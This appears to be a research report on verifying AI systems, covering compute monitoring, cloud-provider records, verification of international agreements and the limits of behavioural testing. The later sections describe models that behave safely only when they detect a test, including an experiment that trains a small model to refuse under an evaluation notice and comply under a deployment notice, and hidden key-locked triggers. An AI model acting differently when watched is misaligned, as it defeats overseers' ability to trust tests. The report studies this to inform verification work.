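# Verifying how AI systems behave: observation, testing, interruption and audit

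## What is being verified, and what AI systems depend on

Verification of AI means checking whether a specific claim about an AI system, its developer or its use of computing power is true. A typical claim would be a company's statement that an agent does not act outside the permissions its developer gave it. An agent is a system that can open files, write code and send requests over the internet with little supervision.

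Several parties could try to check it. The company has the fullest records of what the agent did, and the strongest interest in a favourable answer. The cloud provider whose machines run the agent can see which accounts it used and where its network traffic went. An outside laboratory can put the agent in a mock office with a locked file and watch whether it tries to get in. A regulator with legal powers can demand the logs and question the engineers. A foreign government may have little more than satellite pictures and what its intelligence services collect. These parties could be checking somewhat different things, because the sentence could mean that the agent has kept within its permissions so far, that it nearly always does, or that nothing in it would ever lead it to exceed them.

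A verifier checks a claim without relying on the word of whoever made it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the party making the claim the "prover", which may be a company or a state. They distinguish verification from enforcement, which means penalising or stopping a violator. They cite a nuclear precedent, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and leaves the response to states, mostly through the UN Security Council. A verifier need not detect a violation directly, since a refusal to cooperate can count as evidence of one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also distinguish verification from evaluation, by which they mean any measurement of a system's properties. For example, scoring a model on a hacking test is evaluation, while verification would involve confirming that the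 developer ran the test on the model it sells and got the score it published.

In this report, the developer is the company or state body that trains an AI system and usually also runs it. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's request. Both use compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips can run it. During training, developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

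### Observation, testing, interruption and audit

Observation means using logs, network traffic or power use to track what a system or its hardware does in ordinary operation. It helps check claims about what has happened and how much compute was used. A complete log would show whether an AI agent opened a file without permission, while a power meter would show only that the chips were busy. The weakness of logs is that the developer usually runs the software that writes them.

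Testing means choosing the inputs and watching the response. It can reach situations that have not yet arisen in use, so it suits claims about what a system can do and how often it does it under given conditions. Baker and colleagues note that tests of publicly available products miss systems that outsiders cannot reach, such as those used in a large disinformation operation. A dishonest operator might also recognise the tester from the prompts or internet address and fake the result, though they think recognising the tester could be hard. A model's answers also do not reveal its history, so if it lacks an effective safeguard, a tester may be unable to tell whether the safeguard was always too weak or somebody later trained it away.

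Interruption covers pausing a system, withdrawing its permissions and switching it off. Its main use is to limit harm, but it can also help verify a few claims. If an agent's activity stops when the cloud provider cancels its credentials, that is some evidence that people can stop it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a last resort for states that do not trust any monitoring of each other's chips, in which a state powers off or disconnects its chips and lets inspectors from the rival state confirm it. That would be strong evidence that those chips are running nothing, but the state would lose all the useful work they could have done.

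An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims and practices, using information that is not public. Brundage and colleagues list sources such as system logs, the history of a model's checkpoints, board minutes, interviews with staff, and records comparing declared compute with logged compute. Only an audit can directly check claims about what people in the company did, such as whether they ran the safety tests they had promised before a release. How much confidence an audit justifies depends on the auditors' access, which Brundage and colleagues grade in four assurance levels.

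Testing yields behavioural evidence, which comes only from how a system responds to inputs. An audit can add internal evidence from the model's weights, its activity while running or its training records. In practice, the records are easier to check. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, concluded that techniques for reading a model's inner workings were inadequate for verifying them to another party. It described several other things as verifiable immediately or soon, including the amount and location of compute, the origin of training data, and whether a developer had followed a declared safety procedure.

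### The dependencies of a frontier system

Frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, need very large data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest by power in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts available for its computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee followed at 946 megawatts, though it ranks first by computing capacity in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028.

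Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates these numbers from outside the sites, using satellite images, building permits, company statements and sometimes thermal or drone pictures. When it does not know the number of chips, it may infer the power from the visible cooling equipment. About 80 per cent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for New Carlisle would mean a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The estimates are of the power a site could draw, which may be more than it does draw, and one site can host many unrelated jobs. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its dataset covered 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites. The rest was at sites that the dataset leaves out or that Epoch AI has not found.

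Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Some of the companies they rent from are rival developers. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, for example, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Further up the supply chain, a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. But Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a verifier who watched only those five would probably miss most of it.

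Chips and buildings are the best documented of the things AI systems depend on. Power, network links, accounts, staff and money also leave traces, and most of them give somebody a way to intervene.

| Dependency | What it lets an outsider see or stop | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and shipping records indicate how much compute a developer could have. A supplier or government can block new deliveries. | Chip designers and manufacturers; governments, through export controls; the cloud companies that own installed chips |
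| Power | Meters and cooling equipment indicate the size of a site and how busy it is. Cutting the supply stops everything there. | Electricity companies and the site's operator |
| Buildings | Satellite images and permits reveal location and growth. Inspectors, if admitted, can examine the hardware. | The site's owner, local authorities and the state whose territory it is |
| Network links | Traffic patterns may reveal training spread over several sites, or an agent contacting outside servers. An operator can cut the link. | Cloud providers and internet service providers |
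| Accounts and permissions | Account records show who rents the machines and what an agent may reach. The grantor can withdraw either. | Cloud providers, the developer, and any customer who lets an agent into its own systems |
| Staff | Interviews and whistleblowers can expose undeclared work. Employees can refuse to carry it out. | The developer as employer, the employees themselves, and the state through its laws |
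| Money | Financial filings and spending commitments indicate the scale of compute. Funders can hold back the next payment. | Investors, lenders and paying customers |

The means of stopping an AI system vary widely in precision. Cutting the power to a campus halts every customer on it, while cancelling one credential halts only one agent. Cloud providers appear in several rows, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reports a proposal to give them formal duties as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. All of this depends on someone other than the developer holding the control. Outsiders have much less leverage over a state that runs its own data centres on its own grid. Barnett expects even the present leverage to shrink as chips spread and training methods improve.

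### Why training is easier to see than inference

Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the most common kind of AI chip) to train, while the finished model can run on only a few. Training also tends to occupy its chips for months. A project of that size needs a large site, a lot of electricity and many employees, so it appears in most rows of the table.

Almost no verification method would detect a single running copy of an AI system. A copy running on eight chips in a data centre of 100,000 uses less than 0.01 per cent of its capacity. Baker and colleagues expect use on that scale to fall within the margin of error of power sensors, and to need too few people for whistleblowers and interviews to be reliable. Their proposals therefore mainly cover "large-scale" use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips over several months. Security features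 inside the chips, or devices that tap the traffic between them, might detect smaller uses, but versions suitable for verification still need a good deal of development.

Inference for a billion people, however, is as conspicuous as building the model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between serving users and doing research and training, and the whole fleet could draw about 1.9 gigawatts by the end of the year. It is harder to verify what one copy does on one task, as the claim about the agent's permissions requires.

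The law has so far focused on training, the more conspicuous use of compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (elementary arithmetic operations), and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Ansari finds that neither attached any obligation to inference compute. This leaves a gap, because a developer can get more out of a trained model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference. Customers are also harder to check at inference. A company that books a cluster for a training run is a large, identifiable customer with a long contract, whereas requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers,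 many of them generated by programs.

Training can also be hidden. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that an adversary could split a large training run across several smaller, innocent-looking data centres, and that a state that controls its own sites could make training hard to distinguish from inference.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Anyone with suitable chips can then run the model outside the developer's data centres. The developer keeps no logs of that use and can't stop it by cancelling an account. Ansari therefore treats local use of open models as a limit on every control that works through a commercial provider. An audit could still examine how the developer trained such a model, but it would reveal little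 about how other people use it afterwards.

### Presence, rates and absence

The loose sentence about permissions combines claims that need different evidence. "The agent has opened a file it had no permission to open" is a presence claim, a claim that a system can do or has done something. One authentic log entry establishes it.

"The agent does this in fewer than one session in 10,000" is a claim about a rate, so checking it requires counting. If each session independently has a probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 10,000, that chance falls to 5 per cent at about 30,000 sessions. A verifier who has watched 30,000 sessions without a violation can therefore reject any higher rate with 95 per cent confidence, provided those sessions resemble the ones the claim is about.

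"The agent has no hidden objective that would lead it to break its permissions" is an absence claim. One violation might refute it, but even a long run of sessions without violations does not establish it, because the agent might act differently in circumstances that have not arisen.

Developers also make absence claims about themselves. Barnett considers a company that says it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Ordinary training spreads the weights over many chips and leaves many checkpoints behind, so an inspector's failure to find a copy is weak evidence that none exists. Even tamper-proof logs kept throughout training would not prove deletion, because somebody might extract the weights through physical side effects of the hardware. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in audits, the "completeness problem"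 of confirming that a company has disclosed every relevant system and training run.

Absence is easier to verify when a full inventory is possible. If a verifier can account for all the work every chip in a data centre did last month, and none of it was a forbidden training run, no such run took place there. Nobody has a comparable inventory of the situations in which an agent might misbehave.

One view is that outsiders can verify enough about AI systems to make rules and agreements work, because the systems depend heavily on chips, buildings and accounts that other people can inspect or withdraw. The opposing view is that the most important claims are about what a system would not do, and that watching its behaviour cannot establish them.

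## The case that dependence on data centres makes verification possible

People who think outsiders can verify claims about AI usually start from the hardware. Training a frontier model, or serving one to millions of people, takes an enormous amount of compute. That compute comes from chips, which inspectors can count, and most of the relevant chips sit in large data centres owned by a few companies. Because those companies have registered offices and contracts with their customers, a government can demand their records and compare them with chip shipments, electricity use and what its inspectors find on site. If these all agree, the government has checked roughly how much compute a developer used, and on what kind of work, without trusting the developer.

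The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for starting from compute. It is increasingly necessary. The compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade, roughly a millionfold increase. It is detectable, because clusters of that size fill buildings and draw power. It is excludable, meaning that somebody can withhold it, which is much harder with data or algorithms because people can copy them easily. It is quantifiable, for example in operations per second. And it is concentrated among few actors. The Board acknowledges that excludability also makes compute contested, since some countries already use export controls to keep chips from others. A country subject to those controls might reasonably distrust a verification scheme built around the same chips.

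### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

Companies that rent hardware to developers have their own reasons to keep accurate records of its use, including billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments use these companies as intermediaries, much as they already require banks to check who their customers are and airlines to check passengers. They describe four roles for the provider. As a securer, it protects weights and other valuable data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information about who used which machines and for how long. As a verifier, it compares those records with what the customer has declared. As an enforcer, it slows or cuts off access for a customer that has broken the rules.

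Suppose a customer says it is training several small models, each too small to require reporting. The provider's billing system shows that the customer has reserved 60,000 high-end chips in one cluster for 90 days. The network equipment shows all the machines exchanging data with each other in a regular pattern, whereas several unrelated small jobs would normally split them into separate groups. The chips are busy at a steady rate, and very little data passes between the cluster and the internet, which fits training but not a service answering the public. The provider now has good grounds to doubt the declaration and ask for an explanation, without having read any of the customer's code or data.

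The amount of compute is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the fraction of that speed they achieve, and the hours of use. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34 per cent of peak speed. Each new generation of chips is faster, so fewer are needed. The calculation gives the total compute the customer could have used in that time, which is an upper limit on the compute used by any single training run.

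Identifying the type of work is less certain. Heim and colleagues cite experiments in which software used technical data about the machines to tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups, and an error rate of 5 per cent may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator. A customer could also disguise its work, for instance by using a less efficient algorithm. This wastes compute, which is expensive when the run costs tens of millions of dollars, though a state might be willing to pay.

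Without seeing a customer's code and data, a provider cannot tell which dataset the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. This also limits enforcement, because a provider can easily shut down an account but would have to look inside the customer's jobs to pick out one dangerous model.

A customer could also split a large run between providers so that each sees only a harmless part. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually takes about ten times the compute of the last. If the reporting threshold is set just above the compute used for existing models, an evader would need more than ten providers with enough capacity, and all of them would have to miss the evasion. This is a good answer for runs far above the threshold, but a run of twice the threshold would need only three providers. The reply therefore depends on regulators keeping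 the threshold up to date and on providers sharing some information.

The more serious gap is that several leading developers, including Google and Meta, own their data centres, so they would keep the records used to check their own claims. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspection by the regulator for such cases, which in effect concedes that the provider's records are not enough there. Their proposal also took the US executive order as its legal starting point, and the government has since revoked that order. The technical argument does not depend on the order, but the legal duty would need a new basis.

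Under an international version, developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and providers would confirm the notification before giving them access to the machines. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers this technically feasible but warns that developers could rent capacity in another jurisdiction to escape checks that depend on where the hardware is.

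### Looking for violations by a state

A government that intends to violate an AI agreement will not ask its cloud companies to report the violations. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) assume such a government and examine how others could detect a forbidden training run or a forbidden data centre. They identify ten methods and group them by the cooperation each requires.

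Five need no access to the suspected country:

- satellite and thermal imaging
- whistleblowers
- monitoring of energy use
- customs records
- tracking of large payments

All of these methods have precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to help plan inspections, and three whistleblowers received $83 million for helping US regulators win a $415 million settlement from Merrill Lynch in 2016. Wasil and colleagues also list ways to evade each method. A state could put its data centre underground and pump the heat into a lake, or build it inside a power station, where its power consumption would not stand out. It could pay through shell companies, keep the staff small and secretive, and make its own chips or rely on old ones.

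The proposed answer is to combine methods, since an underground site still needs chips that may have crossed a border. This works well when each trick defeats only one method. But a state with its own chip industry and its own banks could evade both customs records and payment tracking, so the five methods offer less protection against the most capable states than their number suggests.

Three further methods need the country's consent: inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. At the developers, inspectors would interview staff and examine documents and training records. The last two methods need special hardware, either chips that report their location or chips that send an alert when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose. Both still require research, and nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Inspections also partly depend on special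 hardware. An inspector can count the chips in a hall by walking through it, but finding out whether they performed a forbidden training run last month would probably require chips that keep activity logs.

Wasil and colleagues referred readers to a more detailed study of what happens inside known data centres, then in preparation at RAND, a US research institute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues published that study in 2025, and it also covers large-scale use of finished models.

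### Agreements that states could verify

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford, July 2025) makes the most thorough case for optimism. It explains the value of verification with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from restraint but each is tempted to cheat. Restraint can last if each side expects to deal with the other again and can detect cheating soon enough to respond. On this view, a quick but imperfect check can make an agreement worth signing.

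They find that many international agreements on AI appear verifiable without speculative advances in technology, some with existing hardware and others after major investment. Some agreements face both technical and political barriers, especially detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. They also find that near-term research and policy can make later agreements cheaper to verify and less threatening to signatories' security.

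| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies through the computations involved | No | Maybe |
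| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited degree | To a limited degree |

The agreements that states could verify in 2025 were mostly about sharing and pooling, which have old precedents such as the European Coal and Steel Community. States could not yet verify rules on how anyone trains or runs AI. For those rules, the first finding is therefore a forecast of what a serious programme could build.

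Harack and colleagues make that forecast under four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The first is that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so watching only the largest buildings would fail. The second is that algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of compute produces far more capability. The third is that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and the fourth is that treaties may need to cover even that work in detail. If any of these assumptions proves too pessimistic, verification gets easier and the same plans should still work. Harack and colleagues also say that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable unless governments have the political will to verify them.

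Their main proposal tries to let a state prove that it obeyed a rule without showing its secrets to a rival:

1. As a data centre runs a job, special hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes what the data were without revealing them.
2. The state later takes the actual data to a neutral data centre, which both sides built and both guard.
3. Machines there confirm that the data match the earlier commitment, so the state cannot substitute an innocent job.
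4. They run the agreed checks, and only the result leaves the building.

The commitments could come from confidential computing, a security feature that some AI chips already have, or from new devices on the network links between machines. Harack and colleagues think that hardware outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, while new features inside the chips would take years. A rival would also struggle to trust features built into a chip, because nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

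This case depends heavily on the neutral data centre, which would hold some of the most sensitive data either state possesses. The Oxford report acknowledges that the centre faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and calls its feasibility a major crux. Experts also disagree about hardware in general. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, their estimates for mechanisms that rival states could rely on range from tens of millions of dollars and two years to total impossibility. The optimistic publications also share contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent teams would be. Harack, Trager, Brundage and Scher, who all co-wrote the Oxford report, took part in the roundtable that informed the UN brief, and Trager also co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*.

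### How counting can establish an absence

A full account of a data centre's work can rule out a forbidden training run there. Harack and colleagues extend this idea to incomplete accounts. Because the supply of compute is finite, the more of it a verifier can account for, the smaller any hidden activity must be. They propose building agreements around declared sites and searching separately for undeclared ones.

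The estimated run of 60,000 chips for 90 days takes 5.4 million chip-days. A country with a million comparable chips has 90 million chip-days available over the same period, so a verifier who accounts for more than 94 per cent of them leaves too few for the run. If the cheater takes a year, the country has 365 million chip-days available, and the verifier must account for about 98.5 per cent. Better algorithms would raise the requirement further. The calculation also assumes that the country has no more than a million chips. Secret production would make that count too low, although the money and engineers that a state devotes to known factories are not available for hidden ones.

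Harack and colleagues argue that random checks would be enough to catch a major attempt to evade the count by splitting a run into small jobs. If a cheater divides a run into 1,000 jobs and the verifier examines a random 1 per cent of all jobs, the chance that none of the cheater's jobs is examined is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. To catch the cheater, the verifier must also recognise a single job as part of a larger run, which may be harder.

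### What the chips cannot tell

Knowing what chips are doing is different from knowing what a model will do, and people who argue that monitoring compute makes verification possible mostly accept this. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements that are solely about intentions, because nobody can verify them. They focus on how developers create models because they expect that to be easier to govern than later uses. They describe the verification of AI agents, and of systems designed to use outside tools, as underexplored. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even tamper-proof power meters and bandwidth monitors could not reveal the content of a computation.

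Almost every method would miss a single running copy, and counting chips has other gaps too. Harack and colleagues point out that the most powerful gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a complete inventory would have to include them and therefore cover a great many ordinary computers.

Even a perfect inventory could not show that something is absent from the model itself. If the whole Oxford scheme worked, a verifier could confirm that a company trained its agent on the declared data, ran exactly the resulting weights and obtained the reported score on an agreed test. The verifier still would not know that the agent has no hidden objective, that it lacks a dangerous ability which the test failed to bring out, or that it would keep within its permissions in an untested situation.

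## The case that observing behaviour cannot prove an AI system safe

Suppose two agents have access to the same company's files. The first would not open a locked file in any situation. The second opens locked files unless something in its surroundings suggests a test, in which case it acts exactly like the first. An outside laboratory runs each agent through 30,000 sessions in a mock office. The office looks artificial enough that the second agent always acts as if it is being tested, so neither log shows a violation. The laboratory cannot tell from the logs which agent is which, and 30,000 more sessions in the same office would not help.

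If test sessions resemble real use, 30,000 clean ones let a verifier reject any violation rate above one in 10,000, but the second agent's sessions do not resemble real use. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone. It might have learned in training to associate the look of a test with the response that earned a good score. The argument holds even if such agents are rare, because both agents would produce a clean record, and that record cannot prove which one the laboratory has.

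In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) traces the difficulty to testers' usually unstated assumption that a system follows the same policy, or rule for choosing actions, in tests and in real use. Good behaviour in tests is probabilistic evidence of good behaviour afterwards if this assumption holds, but otherwise the same test results fit several policies that lead to very different behaviour outside the tests.

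### The indistinguishability theorem

In February 2026 he also turned this argument into a theorem. A hypothesis θ about a model specifies the model's policy π_θ(a | h, z), the probability that it takes action a given the history h of the session so far and a signal z. The signal is anything the model can observe that is correlated with being tested, such as a safety notice at the start of its instructions or an unusual format. Evaluation awareness means that a model's behaviour depends on such a signal, whether or not the model has any concept of a test.

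Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under a test regime E if they give every possible test record D the same probability:

P(D | θ, E) = P(D | θ′, E) for every D

According to the theorem, a model that is safe everywhere and a model that is safe only under test can be indistinguishable in this sense. It rests on three main assumptions:

- The tests are finite, so they cover only some of the situations the model could meet.
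- The model's policy can use the signal, acting one way when it is present and another way when it is absent.
- The tester has behavioural evidence only.

The theorem also requires there to be two possible policies that agree in every tested situation but differ elsewhere. That is plausible for anything as flexible as a large language model.

For the proof, consider the probability of one test session. At each step i the tester presents something, o_i, and the model responds with an action, a_i. Adding up over the possible values of the signal gives:

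P(h | θ, E) = Σ_z P(z | E) × Π_i [ P(o_i | h_{i−1}) × π_θ(a_i | h_{i−1}, o_i, z) ]

The term P(z | E) depends only on how the tester set up the test, and P(o_i | h_{i−1}) only on what the tester does next. Only the last term depends on the model, and by assumption it is the same for both hypotheses throughout the tests. Every session therefore has the same probability under both, and so does every record made up of sessions. Any rule that returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" based on the record is therefore as likely to return "safe" for one model as for the other.

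The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. If two models act alike in every test, they pass the same tests. It is less obvious that real systems can meet the assumptions, so he backed the theorem with a simulation and an experiment.

In the simulation, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails always line the bridge across the lava in the tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it does not. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In deployment, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent.

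### A language model that switches

The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model whose weights Meta has published. It was trained on about 1,500 examples, in which the same request could appear under a notice announcing either an evaluation or ordinary deployment. The model learned to answer with a refusal label under the evaluation notice and a compliance label under the deployment notice. The labels stood in for full answers, so the experiment produced no harmful text. On requests outside the training data, the model gave the right label every time under both notices. A tester who always used the evaluation notice would have seen only the refusal label.

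The switch was fragile. When he reworded the notices but kept their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 trials. In two thirds of the trials it gave no valid label, and 959 of the 960 valid labels were refusals, whichever notice came first. He treats this as a further source of uncertainty, since good behaviour under one wording is little evidence of behaviour under another. But a tester who varied the wording would quickly have noticed something odd about this model.

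This example proves that a model can have a hidden switch. It is weak evidence about how often such models arise, because he put the switch there deliberately. One might object that training tends to favour simple policies, and that a hidden switch makes a policy more complicated. He replies that a small dataset and standard training methods were enough to create one. This shows that training can produce a switch when the examples reward it, but not that it does so when nobody intends it. How often current models recognise tests is a separate, empirical question.

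He considers behavioural tests indispensable for assessing capabilities and filtering out incompetent systems, and he denies that good behaviour under test implies deception. But he objects to treating a good test result as proof that a system will behave well outside the test.

### When tests seldom reach the dangerous case

The theorem covers the extreme case in which the tests never trigger the bad behaviour. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses the case in which they trigger it rarely. This too can happen without any deception. For example, a self-driving car may be tested on data with hardly any snow, then used where it snows on nearly every trip.

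Let ε be the share of test inputs that trigger the bad behaviour, δ the share in real use, L the extra harm those inputs cause on a scale from 0 to 1, and m the number of tests, drawn at random. In the least favourable case, any estimate of the harm in real use will be wrong on average by at least:

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose one test input in 100,000 contains the trigger, half the inputs in real use contain it, and L is 1. After 10,000 tests, there is still a 90 per cent chance that none contained the trigger, and the expected error is at least 11 percentage points. A million tests would bring this lower bound almost to zero. But if no test input contains the trigger (ε = 0), as when an agent recognises every test, the bound stays at 12.5 percentage points however many tests the laboratory runs.

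The result is much weaker against a tester who chooses each input based on earlier answers. The bound is then (εL/4) × (1 − mε), or about two in a million in the same example. A large gap reappears if the trigger works like a cryptographic lock, so that an operator with a secret key can activate it but a tester without the key cannot find it in any feasible time. A malicious developer could in principle build such a trigger, but it is much less clear that ordinary training would produce one.

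### How the assumptions can fail

If a model cannot tell tests from real use, its policy has no signal to act on, and the second assumption fails. A model may also be able to tell them apart only partly. Santos-Grueiro shows that the amount of information a model has about which setting it is in limits how much its behaviour can differ between the two. One form of the bound is V ≤ √(2I), where V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of behaviour, and I is the mutual information between signal and setting, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

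Suppose tests and real sessions are equally common and a yes-or-no signal lets the model guess correctly 60 per cent of the time. Then I is about 0.02 and V is at most 0.2. An agent that opens locked files in 1 per cent of its test sessions could do so in at most 21 per cent of real ones. If the signal is right 90 per cent of the time, the limit on the difference rises to about 86 percentage points. Weak signals can also add up over a long session. With no signal, V is zero and the calculation from 30,000 sessions is valid again. Even then, a finite number of tests can bound how often violations happen but cannot show that they never will.

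Developers might try to make models less sensitive to such signals. Santos-Grueiro tested a training method for this on two open models, and it reduced test-dependent failures without measurable loss of usefulness. But in some cases the signal was still readable from the model's internal activity after the bad behaviour disappeared, and in others the bad behaviour came back as he applied the method more strongly.

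The third assumption fails if the verifier has internal evidence. Two models that give identical answers may compute them differently, and a record that includes the computation can then separate them. Srivastava calculates how many samples a verifier would need with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. To estimate the harm in real use to within ε_R, with a probability of failure of at most η, it is enough to have:

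m ≥ 18/(γ² ε_R²) × ln(12/η)

The number γ measures the probe's quality and lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.8, an estimate within five percentage points at 95 per cent confidence takes about 62,000 samples, which is feasible. However, this verifier can draw samples from real use, which the outside testers in the other results could not, so some of the advantage may come from the samples rather than the probe. The calculation also takes γ as given, but a verifier looking for a hidden objective in a frontier model would first have to establish that the probe detects it.

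### Rice's theorem

A different limit comes from the theory of computation, and it applies even to a verifier who can read a program's entire code. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Suppose a checker could correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever open a locked file. Given any program A, one can write a program B that runs A in isolation, where A cannot touch any files, and then opens a locked file. B opens the file only if A stops, so running the checker on B would reveal whether A stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

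The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to check a particular one. For example, a two-line program that prints a greeting clearly opens no files. Engineers also work around the theorem by accepting only programs written in a restricted form that makes checking possible, or by using checkers that reject all unsafe programs and some safe ones.

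A language model with a fixed limit on the length of its input and output has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle a verifier could try them all. In practice this is impossible, because there are 10^400 possible sequences of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The obstacles to a proof about one particular model are its size and the difficulty of defining "safe" precisely enough to prove anything, which are serious but do not follow from Rice's theorem.

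### The claim that advanced AI is unverifiable

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), the computer scientist Yampolskiy describes unverifiability as a fundamental limit on checking mathematical proofs, software, the behaviour of intelligent agents and all formal systems. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes this definition.

His main argument is a regress. A proof deserves only as much trust as the person or program that checked it. That checker might be wrong, so it needs a checker too, and so on. The chain usually ends with a single human, whose reasoning nobody can verify with present technology. Confidence can keep growing but never reaches 100 per cent. He argues that the same limit applies to AI, since an AI system can itself serve as a checker. He concludes that AI, and superintelligence even more so, is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

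The regress is real, but it applies equally to a school arithmetic book or the software in a lift, so it is no reason to think AI is harder to verify than other things people rely on. Yampolskiy himself accepts that probabilistic checking can provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". If three independent checkers each miss one error in ten, one error in a thousand gets past all three, and a regulator might well accept that rate.

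He also proposes that, in AI, capability and control trade off like position and momentum in quantum mechanics, so that a more capable system is less likely to be predictable, controllable or verifiable. He offers this as an analogy and does not derive it. He supports it partly with a remark by the computer scientist Gerwin Klein that nobody can verify the safety of a system built to show truly unexpected behaviour. But a verifier may be able to establish a limit on behaviour without predicting it in detail. For example, it is easy to make sure that a strong chess program plays only legal moves, even though nobody can foresee every move it will make.

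The indistinguishability theorem is narrower than Yampolskiy's account, but it is a more serious problem for a verifier who relies on tests. On Yampolskiy's account, more checking always brings more confidence, but under the theorem's assumptions, more testing of the same kind does not help at all to tell a safe model from one that is safe only under test.

### What laws ask testers to show

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) say in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that legislators and regulators increasingly want evidence about properties of this kind. They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the conclusion. Fragile assurance means relying on such claims, which may still be true. Suppose a developer publishes clean test results to show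 that its agent has no hidden objective. Other laboratories may be able to repeat the tests, but the claim is still fragile because an agent that hid its objective would get the same results.

They define the audit gap as the distance between the access that a law's accepted evidence presupposes and the access that independent verifiers can get. They measure both on a scale of five levels:

1. putting questions to the model and observing its answers
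2. also reading the developer's documentation
3. seeing some of the model's internal activity, usually under a confidentiality agreement
4. having the full weights, the training data and access to the training process
5. checking with the legal powers of a state

There is a gap whenever the law presupposes a higher level (A) than verifiers can reach (V). V was set at the highest level that organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator METR routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

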